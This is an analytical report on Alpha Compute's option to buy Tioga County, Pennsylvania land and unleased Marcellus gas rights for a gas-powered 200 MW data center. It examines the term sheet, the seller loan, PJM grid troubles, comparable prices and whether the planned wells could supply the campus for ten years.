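# Alpha Compute's plan to buy Pennsylvania land and gas rights for a 200-megawatt data center

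## What was announced, and why data centers want their own gas

Alpha Compute Corp. is a very small Nasdaq-listed company that rents out specialized chips used to run artificial intelligence. On August 11, 2026, it announced a plan to build a data center in northern Pennsylvania and power it with natural gas from wells on the same property. The first stage would have a capacity of 200 megawatts (MW), and the site could later expand to 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW). The price for the land and gas rights is $55 million.

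Alpha Compute had signed a binding term sheet when it announced the plan, but it did not own the land or gas rights and had no duty to buy them. A term sheet is a short document that sets the main terms of a deal before lawyers write the full contract. A binding one commits the parties to those terms, usually under conditions. According to the announcement text published in BIC Magazine, an industrial trade publication, this one gives an Alpha Compute subsidiary an exclusive option, which means the subsidiary may buy at the set price and the sellers may not sell to anyone else in the meantime. The site is undeveloped, with no power plant or data center.

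Alpha Compute's existing business is small compared with the Pennsylvania plan. It has installed graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at two sites, in Canada and Sweden, both running on hydroelectric power. It specializes in confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even while the chips are processing it. Chief executive Brittany Kaiser presented the Pennsylvania plan as combining domestic energy production with secure computing.

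Within hours, CFi.CN's *AI算力抢电激烈 Alpha Compute 5500万投宾州建数据中心* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, added that operations were expected to start in the third quarter of 2027. It put further spending on the campus, including the power connection, at about $500 million, and said that the company expected to complete the follow-on agreements within 60 days, which would have been by October 10. The hoped-for customers were government agencies, the military and private firms with sensitive data, but only Alpha Compute itself had made a commitment, which was conditional, to take the power and computing space.

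The company did not at first name the county. The next day, *MDN Sleuths Out Location of New 200 MW PA Gas Data Center* (2026), from Marcellus Drilling News, a trade site that covers the region's gas industry, identified it as Tioga County. *MDN Was Right* (2026), published after the company confirmed the location, attributes the identification to "some division on a tax-assessment number". The announcement includes a county assessor's estimate that such a project could add $2.08 billion to taxable value, a rise of roughly 54%, which implies that the county's current total is about $3.85 billion.

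### How much 200 megawatts is

A constant 200 MW adds up to about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fortune (2025) equated 4.5 gigawatts, the planned output of a gas-fired data center campus at Homer City in western Pennsylvania, with the needs of about 3 million homes. At that rate of 1.5 kilowatts per home, 200 MW would supply about 133,000 homes.

The number of chips is harder to estimate because a data center also uses power for cooling. In *AWS Berwick*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon site in Berwick, Pennsylvania, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, on 108 MW of power for computing equipment alone. Epoch AI projects 145,000 on 169 MW by the third quarter of 2027. At those ratios, 200 MW of computing equipment would be equivalent to roughly 150,000 to 170,000 H100s. The number would be lower if the 200 MW in Alpha Compute's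 plan must also power the cooling, and higher with more efficient chips.

Epoch AI puts Berwick's capital cost at $4.1 billion, about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, 200 MW would cost around $7.6 billion, fifteen times the $500 million in further spending that CFi.CN reported for Alpha Compute's campus. The $500 million can therefore pay for only part of a campus full of chips.

### Owning gas and getting it out of the ground

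In Pennsylvania, one person can own a field and another the gas beneath it. This happens when a landowner sells the surface and keeps the mineral rights, or the reverse. After a few generations of sales and inheritances, it can be hard to establish who owns what. Owners can also divide the rights by depth, such as between the Marcellus and the deeper Utica, two gas-bearing rock layers. The Tioga County deal covers Marcellus rights under about 1,800 acres and excludes existing leases in the Utica and below. It also includes some surface land and "pore space", the tiny voids in underground rock, where the company is considering storing carbon dioxide.

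Most people who own gas rights lease them to a gas company, which drills and pays them a royalty, a share of the revenue from the gas it produces. The Marcellus rights in this deal are unleased, so if a title check confirms that the sellers own them, a buyer could develop the gas and would owe no royalty on it. That is a large part of the attraction for a company that wants to burn the gas itself.

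Shale is so dense that gas barely moves through it, so a crew has to drill sideways and crack the rock. The crew drills down to the gas-bearing layer, gradually turns the drill and continues horizontally through the shale. Drillers call this horizontal stretch the lateral. The crew then lines the hole with steel pipe and cement, punches small holes through the lining and pumps in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the shale, the sand holds the cracks open, and gas flows into the well. This last stage is called completion, and a well can remain drilled but uncompleted for years, producing no gas.

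Alpha Compute's plan includes twelve Marcellus wells drilled from two pads (the cleared sites that hold the wellheads). Their horizontal sections, or laterals, would average about 13,000 feet (2.5 miles), for a total of nearly 30 miles. A shale well produces the most gas at the start and then declines steeply, whereas a data center needs about the same amount of power every day. An operator running a data center on shale wells therefore has to spread the drilling over time or have a backup source of gas.

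### Power behind the meter

A utility's meter marks the point where the public grid ends and the customer's own wiring begins. Power is "behind the meter" if the customer makes it and uses it on the same site, without passing it through the grid. At the Tioga County site, gas from the wells would fuel turbines that power the computers. The company said the campus would add no demand to the regional grid.

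The arrangement lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the site then lacks the backup that the grid provides. When a turbine fails on the grid, customers hardly notice because hundreds of other plants are running. An isolated site needs spare turbines or some other backup. The announcement, as carried by BIC Magazine, mentions high-pressure interstate gas pipelines next to the acreage and a 115-kilovolt power line with substations nearby, either of which could provide support. Using either would require agreements with its owner.

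A developer that generates power on site can still buy its gas from a nearby pipeline. Executive chairman Enzo Villani justified owning the gas by arguing that control of computing requires control of the infrastructure below it, including the fuel. The company also expects its power to cost 5.85 cents per kilowatt-hour, including drilling and turbines, compared with what it says is a prevailing rate of 8 to 10 cents for commercial and industrial customers in the region. It added that the assumptions behind its figure still need validation. Owning the wells would protect the campus from a rise in gas prices, but the company would bear the loss if the wells underperform.

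### The trouble with the grid

Developers elsewhere have a similar motive. CFi.CN described them as bringing their own energy to avoid waiting for a grid connection. PJM Interconnection operates the grid and the wholesale power market in Pennsylvania and all or part of a dozen other states. During 2026 PJM tried to change how it deals with data centers, but the rules were still unsettled in November.

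The underlying problem is a shortage of power plants. PJM expected data center demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038, according to Ethan Howland's Utility Dive article *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). That is 350 times the first stage of Alpha Compute's campus. PJM had already missed its target for reserve margin, the spare capacity that a grid keeps above its expected peak. Its regular capacity auction pays power plants to be available in future years. The auction's results added to the "alarm bells" for the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), according to Howland's *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (2026). FERC regulates interstate power markets and must approve changes to PJM's rules.

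PJM's board responded in July with two proposals, according to *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026). One was a special "backstop" auction to buy extra power supply. The other would let new data centers that brought no new supply of their own connect to the grid if they agreed to be the first to lose power when it ran short. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected FERC's response to affect "data center development timelines", among other things.

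PJM had planned to take offers in the backstop auction from September 30 to October 21. Howland (2026) reported on September 30, in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, that FERC had approved only a small part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and that PJM had postponed the auction. The dispute is over who pays for power plants that the region needs mainly because of data centers. PJM had said its plan would work only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts.

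The second ruling came ten days after the first, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC kept two small parts of the connection plan and rejected the rest. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Developers could no longer count on connecting early by agreeing to have their power cut first, but this did not affect those with their own power plants and no grid connection.

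The case for leaving the grid weakened somewhat in November. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites Jefferies analysts who said the backstop auction might seek as little as 630 MW, down from 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large new customers. A cut of more than 90% suggests that the earlier target included a lot of demand that utilities no longer expect, at least on the same schedule. If so, the grid may have more room than it seemed to have in the summer. But a developer still can't tell from the lower target when it can connect or on what terms, and Alpha Compute was aiming for 2027.

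### Why Pennsylvania

CFi.CN attributed Pennsylvania's popularity with data center developers to its gas, substantial existing power infrastructure and proximity to East Coast cities. Politicians have also encouraged developers. At a summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, state officials and company leaders presented up to $90 billion in data center and energy investments, according to Data Center Frontier's *Pennsylvania Raises Its Game in the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2025).

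Amazon has announced $20 billion in spending on two data center complexes in Pennsylvania. *Amazon's $20 billion bet on new Pennsylvania data centers* (Levy, 2025) reports that one is beside a nuclear plant, and that the plan to connect it more or less directly to the plant drew federal scrutiny. When a data center takes power from a nuclear plant that already serves the public, less is left for the grid. New gas turbines on a new site do not raise that objection, and several Pennsylvania developers have chosen on-site gas. The owners of Homer City planned seven turbines at an old coal station. At Shippingport, on another former coal site, Aligned Data Centers plans a 2-gigawatt campus with fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Environmental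 Protection intends to approve the air permit.

The closest precedent for Alpha Compute's idea is in Westmoreland County, where TECfusions powers a data center with gas turbines above Marcellus wells that it owns. In August 2026 it announced that the site was serving a paying customer. So the combination can work, but TECfusions took nineteen months to get there after buying the property, a former Alcoa research campus. Marcellus Drilling News' *TECfusions Flips the Switch at New Kensington SWPA AI Data Center* (2026) describes the capacity now running as a small first part of a promised 3 gigawatts. Alpha Compute hoped to start in a quarter that ended less than fourteen months after its term sheet, on land with nothing built on it, and it had not yet bought the land or the gas rights.

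### Timeline

The one completed purchase in the sequence below is that of a second, much cheaper site in Elk County.

- August 11, 2026: Alpha Compute announces the binding term sheet for the Tioga County site.
- September 10, 2026: The company confirms the county and announces an amendment that cuts the cash due at closing to $8 million, with the sellers lending the other $47 million at 6%, according to *Alpha Compute Secures $47 Million in Seller Financing* (2026).
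- September 22, 2026: The company announces a $5.5 million deal for an old oil field, where it plans another data center, as reported in Marcellus Drilling News' *Alpha Compute's 2nd PA Data Center Site Comes with 75 Oil Wells* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: The company revises its account of the second site, adding an uncompleted Marcellus test well, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Alpha Compute Walks Back Oil Claims, Adds a Marcellus Test Well* (2026).
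- November 19, 2026: The company announces that it has completed the second purchase, at Wilcox in Elk County, as reported in EconoTimes' *Alpha Compute Closes $5.5 Million Deal for Pennsylvania Energy Site* (2026).

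## What the contract gives the company, and what it does not

Alpha Compute Management, LLC, a subsidiary of the listed company, holds the option to buy the Tioga County site. The owner of a limited liability company doesn't normally have to pay its debts. If the purchase went wrong, the sellers would therefore have a claim mainly against the subsidiary, unless the parent company had guaranteed its obligations.

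### Who has promised what

An ordinary land contract commits both sides. Granville Township's *Purchase and Sale Agreement for Ellinger and Collins Property* (2026), for a property in central Pennsylvania, has the usual wording: "Seller agrees to convey to Buyer, and Buyer agrees to purchase from Seller". If either side backs out without a valid reason, the other can go to court. An option commits only the seller, so the Tioga County sellers have to sell if Alpha Compute chooses to buy and the deal meets its conditions.

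The term sheet therefore binds the sellers more than it binds Alpha Compute. If they tried to sell to someone else, Alpha Compute could ask a court to stop the sale or award damages. Alpha Compute has to keep to the agreed terms if it goes ahead. Binding term sheets often also require both sides to negotiate the full contract in good faith, which would prevent the sellers from suddenly demanding $70 million.

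Descriptions of the deal have tended to be unclear about what the contract gives the company. Marcellus Drilling News wrote in August of a binding term sheet "to buy" the gas rights. The company's August 21 market update, carried in Webull's *Alpha Compute Reports Total Gamee Revenue And Alpha-01 Cash Receipts For July* (2026), referred to an exclusive option to purchase a "200MW Pennsylvania development". The company did have an option, but there was no development to buy, only land and gas rights. According to the same update, the definitive documentation remained subject to customary conditions.

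Exclusivity could keep the sellers from getting a higher price, because developers have been buying land quickly in other parts of northern Pennsylvania. Marcellus Drilling News' *Next NEPA Data Center Land Rush* (2026) reports that Invitium Energy, a joint venture of the utility owner PPL and Blackstone Infrastructure, has deals to buy close to 7,200 acres in Lackawanna County, where it wants to build large gas-fired power plants, possibly with data centers beside them. If that demand reached Tioga County, Alpha Compute could still buy at $55 million while its option lasted. It could also decline to buy if prices fell or the gas looked disappointing.

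Buyers often pay for an option of this kind. The announcement text in BIC Magazine mentions no option fee, only a $3 million deposit. The deposit is due only after the parties sign a definitive Property Purchase Agreement and certain conditions are met or waived. It would count toward the cash Alpha Compute owes at closing.

If the company withdrew before signing the definitive agreement, it would lose what it had spent on lawyers, surveys and gas studies, but no deposit. Withdrawing later could cost more, because purchase agreements commonly let the seller keep the deposit if the buyer changes its mind and require a refund only if a condition fails. At 5.5% of the price, the deposit would give Alpha Compute a limited incentive to finish the purchase.

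### The conditions

According to the announcement, the plan is subject to diligence, title confirmation, permits, financing and definitive agreements. Diligence is the buyer's investigation of what it would be getting, and the company had done some before August. It had identified a flat plateau with about 80 connected acres suitable for the first buildings, and found no faults, sinkholes or karst (rock that water dissolves into cavities). It also had an outside evaluation of the gas.

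Confirming title means tracing the ownership of the gas through old deeds, wills and leases. This work is slow but fairly predictable, and the buyer can pay to have it done. Permits and financing are less predictable because they depend on officials and lenders who have not committed to the project.

A condition usually protects one side, and that side can waive it. For example, if the definitive agreement kept a financing condition for the buyer's benefit, Alpha Compute could sign it and still leave without penalty if it failed to raise the money. How firmly the agreement bound the company would therefore depend on the wording of the conditions. The sellers also have no outside customer, since the only commitment to take the campus's power comes from Alpha Compute Corp., the option holder's parent.

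### What the $55 million would buy

Most of the value probably lies in the gas rights under about 1,800 acres. According to the announcement, these rights cover only certain "Included Formations", so the buyer would own only the gas in the rock layers named in the contract.

The rights carry a 100% net revenue interest, the share of a well's income left after royalties. On leased land the share would be at most 87.5%, because Pennsylvania law requires a royalty of at least one-eighth on gas leases.

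Suppose the title search found that the heirs of a former owner still held a quarter of the gas rights under a 400-acre tract. The sellers could then transfer gas rights equivalent to only 300 acres. At the deal's average price, the missing 100 acres would be worth about $3.1 million, slightly more than the whole deposit. The $55 million is a "base" purchase price, and contracts for gas properties often adjust the base price for such gaps. The Granville Township contract deals with the same risk by covering only the oil, gas, mineral and water rights "held by Seller", so the buyer wouldn't receive any rights the seller turned out not to own.

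The deal excludes the existing leases on the Utica and deeper formations, so Alpha Compute couldn't count on that gas if the Marcellus wells produced less than it hoped. The leaseholder might also want to drill, and a well to the Utica has to pass through the Marcellus. The definitive agreement would need to keep the two companies' wells from interfering with each other, and it should also settle who receives the royalties from the deeper leases.

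The surface part of the deal is harder to value. Some of the surface land and pore space is "held for future development" and is not part of the campus. Even if Alpha Compute owned the pore space, it would need separate rights and approvals to store carbon dioxide there, according to the announcement.

### The sellers' loan

Under the August terms, Alpha Compute would have owed $52 million at closing after paying the deposit. The September 10 amendment lowered the cash portion to $8 million, with the sellers lending the other $47 million, about 85% of the price. If the company still gets credit for its deposit, it would owe another $5 million at closing. Marcellus Drilling News called the loan "the real news" in the company's announcement.

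At 6%, interest on $47 million would be $2.82 million a year, or $235,000 a month, while the company pays only interest. That is about 0.16 cents for each of the 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours that 200 MW would produce in a year. Repaying the whole loan in equal annual installments over ten years would cost about $6.4 million a year, or 0.36 cents per kilowatt-hour. These amounts are small for a working campus, but interest normally starts at closing, and a campus that hadn't opened would have no income to pay it.

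In seller financing, the buyer usually receives no cash. It gets the property and pays most of the price later. The loan described in the announcement, *Alpha Compute Secures $47 Million in Seller Financing*, would therefore not help pay for wells, turbines or chips, though readers could take the headline to mean that the company had raised $47 million to spend. The loan would begin only if the purchase closed.

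The company describes the loan as having "no personal recourse". Recourse is a lender's right to go after a borrower's other assets when the property pledged as collateral doesn't cover the debt. In property lending, the phrase usually means that the lender can take the collateral and nothing else. It could also mean only that no executive or shareholder has personally guaranteed the debt. In that case, the sellers could still pursue the subsidiary, and also the parent if it had guaranteed the debt.

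The sellers also would have no lien, a legal claim on property that secures a debt, on what appears to be the data center itself. This would help Alpha Compute borrow from other lenders, who would want first claim on the chips. Visionary Finance's *Alpha Compute Executes Binding $31.9 Million Non-Recourse GPU Financing* describes a loan that the company has already secured with servers containing Nvidia chips.

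Sellers who finance a purchase normally take a mortgage on the property they sold. If these sellers did so, they could recover the land and gas rights in a default, after collecting $8 million and some interest. That would protect them fairly well, and it may explain why they would lend 85% of the price to such a small company. But the mortgage could make the wells harder to finance, because a bank lending money for drilling would want a claim on the gas, and the sellers might already have the first one. Either the sellers would have to agree to let the bank's claim come first, or the bank would have to accept a claim that ranks behind theirs.

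The loan also makes the $55 million price look higher than it is, because 6% interest is low for a loan to such a small company. Suppose a lender would normally charge Alpha Compute 12%, and the company paid only interest for five years and then repaid the $47 million. The sellers' loan would be worth about $37 million today, so with the $8 million in cash, the deal would be equivalent to a cash price of about $45 million. The 12% rate and the five years are assumptions, but at any normal rate above 6%, the loan would be worth less than $47 million.

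### Is $55 million a reasonable price?

Spread over 1,800 mineral acres, $55 million is about $30,600 an acre, if the surface land and pore space count as free. A search on December 6, 2026, found no recent sale of Marcellus gas rights alone with a public price, which would be the best comparison. The nearest match is Alpha Compute's purchase in Elk County. According to EconoTimes, the company paid $5.5 million there for 321 acres with undeveloped Marcellus and Utica rights, 87 shallow wells and related equipment. That is about $17,100 an acre with everything included.

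At the Elk County price, 1,800 acres would cost about $31 million. The Tioga County price is almost 80% higher per acre and includes neither the Utica leases nor any wells. The higher price may be justified, because the shale's thickness and gas content vary by county, and an acre with twice the recoverable gas can easily be worth twice as much. A single small purchase by the same buyer is also weak evidence of a market price. Still, the gap is large enough that a lender would probably want an independent appraisal of the Tioga County rights.

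Data center land sells for far more. In Salem Township, in Luzerne County, prices have reached $250,000 to $300,000 an acre, according to Marcellus Drilling News. *NEPA Landowner Sells Small Farm to Data Center for $17.8 Million* (2026), from the same publication, reports one farmer's sale in the county. At the Salem Township prices, $17.8 million would buy about 60 to 70 acres.

| Property | Price | Acres | Price per acre | Included |
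|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Tioga County site | $55 million | About 1,800 mineral acres | About $30,600 | Marcellus gas rights, some surface land and pore space |
| Elk County site | $5.5 million | 321 | About $17,100 | Land, Marcellus and Utica rights, 87 shallow wells, equipment |
| Salem Township land | Varies by parcel | Varies by parcel | Up to $250,000–$300,000 | Land for data centers |

The Salem Township prices give a generous estimate of what the surface might add. At those rates, the 80 acres suitable for Alpha Compute's first buildings would be worth $20 million to $24 million. That would leave $31 million to $35 million for the gas, or about $17,200 to $19,400 per mineral acre, close to the Elk County figure. But Salem Township has a large nuclear plant and an Amazon data center complex beside it, while the Tioga County land has no power supply yet. The Tioga County land would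 probably sell for much less, and the gas would then have to be worth most of the $55 million to justify the price.

### Whether the parties have signed a purchase agreement

The 60-day period that CFi.CN reported for the follow-on agreements ended on October 10. The parties amended the term sheet on September 10, halfway through that period, which suggests they were still negotiating and had not signed the full contract.

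A search on December 6, 2026, found no report or company announcement that the parties had signed a definitive agreement for the Tioga County site, extended the option or dropped the deal. The company kept publishing other news, including headlines on MarketBeat (2026), a stock information site, about a contract to lease out chips in Missouri (October 14) and a seat on the board of a computing industry group (October 22). On November 19, it announced that it had completed the Elk County purchase.

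Alpha Compute publicizes its deals readily and would probably have announced a signed agreement for its largest Pennsylvania project, so its silence is some evidence, though not proof, that it hadn't signed. The search covered news and press releases, not the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where a major contract should appear. A reader checking those filings may need the company's former name, Portage Biotech, which MarketBeat was still using in November. The latest filing MarketBeat listed then, dated November 6, was a Schedule 13G/A, a form on which large shareholders report their stakes.

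Missing the October date would not by itself end the deal. The company expected to complete the paperwork within 60 days, but an option lasts until the expiry date the parties agreed on. They can also extend it, and in September they were willing to change other terms. Once it expires, though, the sellers can offer the property to someone else or ask for a higher price.

The Elk County purchase gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps could take. Marcellus Drilling News reported that the company announced on September 22 that it had signed "definitive real estate and asset purchase agreements" there, and it closed the purchase 58 days later. At the same pace, a Tioga County agreement signed in early December would close in early February 2027. The Tioga County purchase could well take longer because it costs ten times as much, depends on a seller loan and involves gas rights under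 more than five times as many acres.

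## Whether the gas can run 200 megawatts for ten years

The purchase makes sense only if the Marcellus Shale under those 1,800 acres can supply enough gas to power the campus. According to the announcement in BIC Magazine, a "third-party evaluation" concluded that gas from the property could supply 200 MW of continuous generation for ten years. The company did not name the evaluator, and a search on December 6, 2026, found neither a name nor a public copy of the evaluation. The search did not cover the company's securities filings.

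In its announcement, the company describes the twelve wells as part of its "development plan", separately from the evaluator's findings, and does not say the evaluator found that twelve wells would be enough. The plan places the two pads on the southeastern edge of the mineral block. The evaluator may have assumed the same twelve wells or a different number, or may have estimated only the gas in the rock. The company has not published a forecast of the wells' annual gas production.

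Because no forecast is available, the calculations below start with the gas the campus would burn and work out how much each well would have to produce. They use typical values for turbines and shale wells where the company gave no figure, so they show what the plan requires but can't show how much gas this particular rock will yield.

### How much gas the campus would burn

A power plant's heat rate is the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that it burns to make one kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of pipeline-quality gas contains about 1,037 Btu. The company plans simple-cycle turbines, which don't reuse their exhaust heat. Efficient new ones burn roughly 9,000 to 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, and older or smaller ones burn 11,000 or more.

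At 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, generating 200 MW takes 2 billion Btu an hour, or 48 billion a day. That is about 46 million cubic feet of gas a day (MMcf/d), or 169 billion cubic feet (Bcf) over ten years.

The plan's twelve laterals total 156,000 feet, so the wells would have to produce an average of 1.08 Bcf per 1,000 feet of lateral within the ten years. The table repeats the calculation for other heat rates.

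| Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Typical plant | Gas per day (MMcf) | Gas in ten years (Bcf) | Needed per 1,000 feet of lateral (Bcf) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,000 | Combined-cycle | 32 | 118 | 0.76 |
| 9,000 | Efficient simple-cycle | 42 | 152 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | Average new simple-cycle | 46 | 169 | 1.08 |
| 11,000 | Older or smaller simple-cycle | 51 | 186 | 1.19 |

Turbine brochures can understate how much gas the plant needs because manufacturers usually quote heat rates using the "lower heating value" of gas, which leaves out the heat carried away by water vapor in the exhaust. Gas sellers use the higher heating value, which is about 11% more. For a turbine advertised at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the figure for calculating how much gas to buy or drill is therefore close to 10,000.

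An isolated plant also tends to run less efficiently than advertised. It may keep an extra turbine running so that the others can pick up the load if one fails. The turbines then run below full power, where they burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

Data centers rarely draw their full rated power all the time. If the campus averaged 80% of 200 MW, it would need about 135 Bcf at a heat rate of 10,000, or 0.87 Bcf per 1,000 feet. But the evaluation refers to 200 MW of continuous generation, so the full 169 Bcf is the right figure for testing that claim.

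The possible expansion to 1 gigawatt would need a great deal of gas from elsewhere. It would take about 231 MMcf/d, or 845 Bcf over ten years. To supply that much, the twelve wells would have to produce 5.4 Bcf per 1,000 feet, and no reasonable forecast for Marcellus wells is that high for that period.

### What each well would have to produce

Each of the twelve wells would have to produce about 14 Bcf in ten years, which is demanding but not unrealistic. Gas companies have commonly forecast about 1.5 to 2.5 Bcf per 1,000 feet for good Marcellus wells over their whole lives, which can last several decades. Because a shale well produces much of its gas early, the first ten years might account for around 70% of the total. A well that met the ten-year target of 1.08 Bcf per 1,000 feet would then produce roughly 1.5 Bcf per 1,000 feet over its lifetime, toward the lower end of that range.

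Those forecasts come from companies that chose where to drill and usually gave each well more room than this plan seems to allow. They also cover a large region where the shale's thickness, depth and pressure vary. The fairest comparison is therefore with the Marcellus wells closest to the site.

That comparison is possible because Pennsylvania requires operators of shale wells to report their production to the state's Department of Environmental Protection, which publishes the figures for each well. A reader who knew the site's location could pick the nearest Marcellus wells with ten years of production, add up each well's output and divide it by the length of the well's lateral. Results near or above 1.1 Bcf per 1,000 feet would support the company's claim, and results around 0.6 would be hard to reconcile with it.

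Estimates based on the older wells would need some adjustment. Crews ten years ago generally drilled shorter laterals and often pumped less sand, so a modern well on the same ground may produce more per foot. Very long laterals can lose part of that gain, because gas from the far end has farther to travel and the rock is harder to crack evenly along the whole length. The planned 13,000-foot laterals are long but not unusual today.

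The excluded Utica might have provided spare gas. In August, Marcellus Drilling News reported that one deep Utica well was still flowing 42 MMcf/d after ten months, which is almost enough to run a 200 MW campus while that rate lasts. But that well is surely one of the better ones, and its output is little evidence of what the Utica under this property could produce.

### Fitting twelve laterals into 1,800 acres

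A shale well drains only the rock that its cracks reach. If two laterals lie too close together, their cracks overlap and they drain some of the same gas. The second well then adds less gas than it would with wider spacing, at the same cost.

Twelve parallel 13,000-foot laterals would fill a rectangle of 1,800 acres (about 78.4 million square feet) if they were about 500 feet apart. Marcellus operators have more often left around 700 to 1,000 feet between laterals, although some have tried tighter spacing. The next table shows how wider spacing would change the plan, assuming the same lateral length and a total need of 169 Bcf.

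| Distance between laterals | Laterals that fit in 1,800 acres | Needed from them per 1,000 feet in ten years (Bcf) | Acres needed for all twelve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 feet | 12 | 1.08 | About 1,800 |
| 750 feet | 8 | 1.63 | About 2,700 |
| 1,000 feet | 6 | 2.17 | About 3,600 |

The company therefore has to choose between placing the wells closer together and needing more gas from each one. At 500 feet apart, the production target per well looks reasonable, but neighboring wells would probably interfere with one another. At 750 feet, they would interfere less, but eight wells would have to produce the gas expected from twelve at 500 feet.

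This calculation also assumes the property is a rectangle about 2.5 miles long and 1.1 miles wide. If the 1,800 acres formed a square, each side would measure about 8,900 feet, and even the 12,500-foot diagonal would be too short for an average lateral. Placing the pads on the southeastern edge would suit a long block running to the northwest, a common direction for Marcellus laterals. But the company hasn't published a map, and gas rights assembled from old farms seldom form a neat rectangle. Any gaps between tracts would force the company to shorten some laterals or route them around the missing land.

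The wells could also run under neighboring land, but Alpha Compute would need a lease or other agreement with whoever controls the gas there. Pennsylvania does not let a driller force unwilling owners into a shared Marcellus unit, so a single owner in the path of a lateral could block it or demand a high price. The neighbors would also be entitled to royalties on their share of the gas, which would reduce the advantage of buying royalty-free rights.

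Another producer may already lease some of the neighboring gas. If so, the natural solution is a joint venture or a trade of acreage, and Alpha Compute said it would work with leading energy organizations already active in the area. Such a partner would bring drilling experience that Alpha Compute lacks, but it would also expect a share of the gas.

A well close to the property line can draw some gas from the other side without a lease. Under the rule of capture, an owner may keep the gas that flows into a well on their own land. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Briggs v. Southwestern Energy* (2020) that the rule still applies when a company cracks the rock, as long as the cracks and fluid don't enter the neighbor's property. Under the same rule, a neighbor's wells could drain gas from the edge of Alpha Compute's land.

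### Steep decline, flat demand

The calculations so far use a single total for ten years of gas. But the campus would need 46 MMcf every day through the end of the tenth year, and shale wells don't produce gas at a constant rate.

A well's output falls to roughly half of its first-year level in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. Real wells differ, but a drop of about half after the first year is typical. Suppose all twelve wells follow this rule, start on the same day and produce exactly 169 Bcf in ten years.

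| Year | Average output of twelve wells (MMcf/d) | Surplus or shortfall against 46 MMcf/d |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 158 | +112 |
| 2 | 79 | +33 |
| 3 | 53 | +7 |
| 4 | 39 | −7 |
| 5 | 32 | −14 |
| 7 | 23 | −23 |
| 10 | 16 | −30 |

The wells would produce the right total amount of gas for ten years, but the timing is badly wrong. About 55 Bcf, a third of the gas, would come out in the first three years, when the campus couldn't burn it. By the tenth year, the wells would supply only about a third of what the turbines needed.

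An operator can hold wells back by partly closing a valve at the wellhead, which leaves most of the unused gas in the rock for later. On the same assumptions, holding them back would let the twelve wells meet the full load for a little over six years. After that, they couldn't produce gas fast enough even with the valves open. This approach also means paying for all twelve wells before the campus has earned anything.

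Drilling in stages makes more sense. The company could begin with four wells, add about two in the second year and then add one or so each year as output from the earlier wells declines. But with wells of this quality, it would need about fifteen to supply the full load for ten years, because a well drilled in the eighth year would produce for only three of the ten. With twelve wells, the gas would begin to fall short during the eighth year, and in the tenth about half the fuel would have to come from somewhere else.

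For twelve staged wells to last the full ten years, each would have to produce about a fifth more gas than the simple division suggests, or around 1.3 Bcf per 1,000 feet of lateral in its first decade. That corresponds to roughly 0.45 Bcf per 1,000 feet in the first year, or an average of 16 MMcf/d from a well with a 13,000-foot lateral. New wells in Tioga County don't yet have ten years of records, but their first-year output can be compared with this figure. A recent well with a 10,000-foot lateral would need to have produced about 4.5 Bcf in its first twelve months to match it.

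The evaluator may have reached "ten years" by dividing the recoverable gas by the campus's annual use, a calculation that would miss this problem. Or the evaluator may have modeled each well's output month by month, in which case the forecast may already solve the problem, perhaps by assuming better wells than these or a different drilling schedule. Publishing the production forecast would show which method the evaluator used.

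On a small property, drilling wells in stages can interrupt production from the existing ones. Fracturing the rock around a new well can push water and sand into nearby wells, so operators usually shut those wells for days or weeks. With laterals 500 feet apart on two shared pads, several of the wells feeding the turbines could be out of service at once. Later wells also tend to produce less gas than the earlier ones next to them, because the older wells have already lowered the pressure in the surrounding rock.

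### Gas from the neighboring pipelines

A pipeline connection would solve most of these problems. The company could sell its early surplus and buy gas when the wells fell short or were shut. The announcement in BIC Magazine mentions no agreement with the owners of the interstate pipelines beside the property.

The campus would burn a modest volume of gas by the standards of an interstate pipeline. In September, Marcellus Drilling News reported federal approval for a 550 MMcf/d expansion of the EGTS system between Pennsylvania and Ohio. The added capacity is twelve times what the campus would burn. Still, a nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity where or when a customer needs it. A data center would want "firm" service, which reserves space on the line. Cheaper "interruptible" service can stop on the coldest days, when homes need the gas for heating and frozen equipment may also reduce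 the wells' output.

Gas was plentiful in the Marcellus and Utica region this fall. Marcellus Drilling News reported in October that spot prices there were near $1 per million Btu, low enough to push drillers to curtail production. At $1, all the fuel for 200 MW would cost about $48,000 a day before pipeline charges. Prices may not stay that low for ten years, but while they do, buying gas to cover a shortfall from the wells would be fairly cheap, and selling the surplus from the early years would bring in little.

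If the wells produce less gas than expected, the shortfall would therefore mostly raise the cost of power for a campus with a firm pipeline contract, but it would leave computers idle at a campus without one. The pipeline connection also matters after the tenth year, because turbines and buildings can last for decades and the twelve wells would by then be supplying only a fraction of the gas the campus needs.

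### What kind of estimate the company has

The oil and gas industry classifies its estimates by how likely the gas is to be produced. The broadest estimate, gas in place, includes all the gas in the rock, most of which may stay there. Alpha Compute has already had trouble with this distinction in Elk County, where it conceded that its figure of 10,000 barrels an acre was oil in place, according to Marcellus Drilling News.

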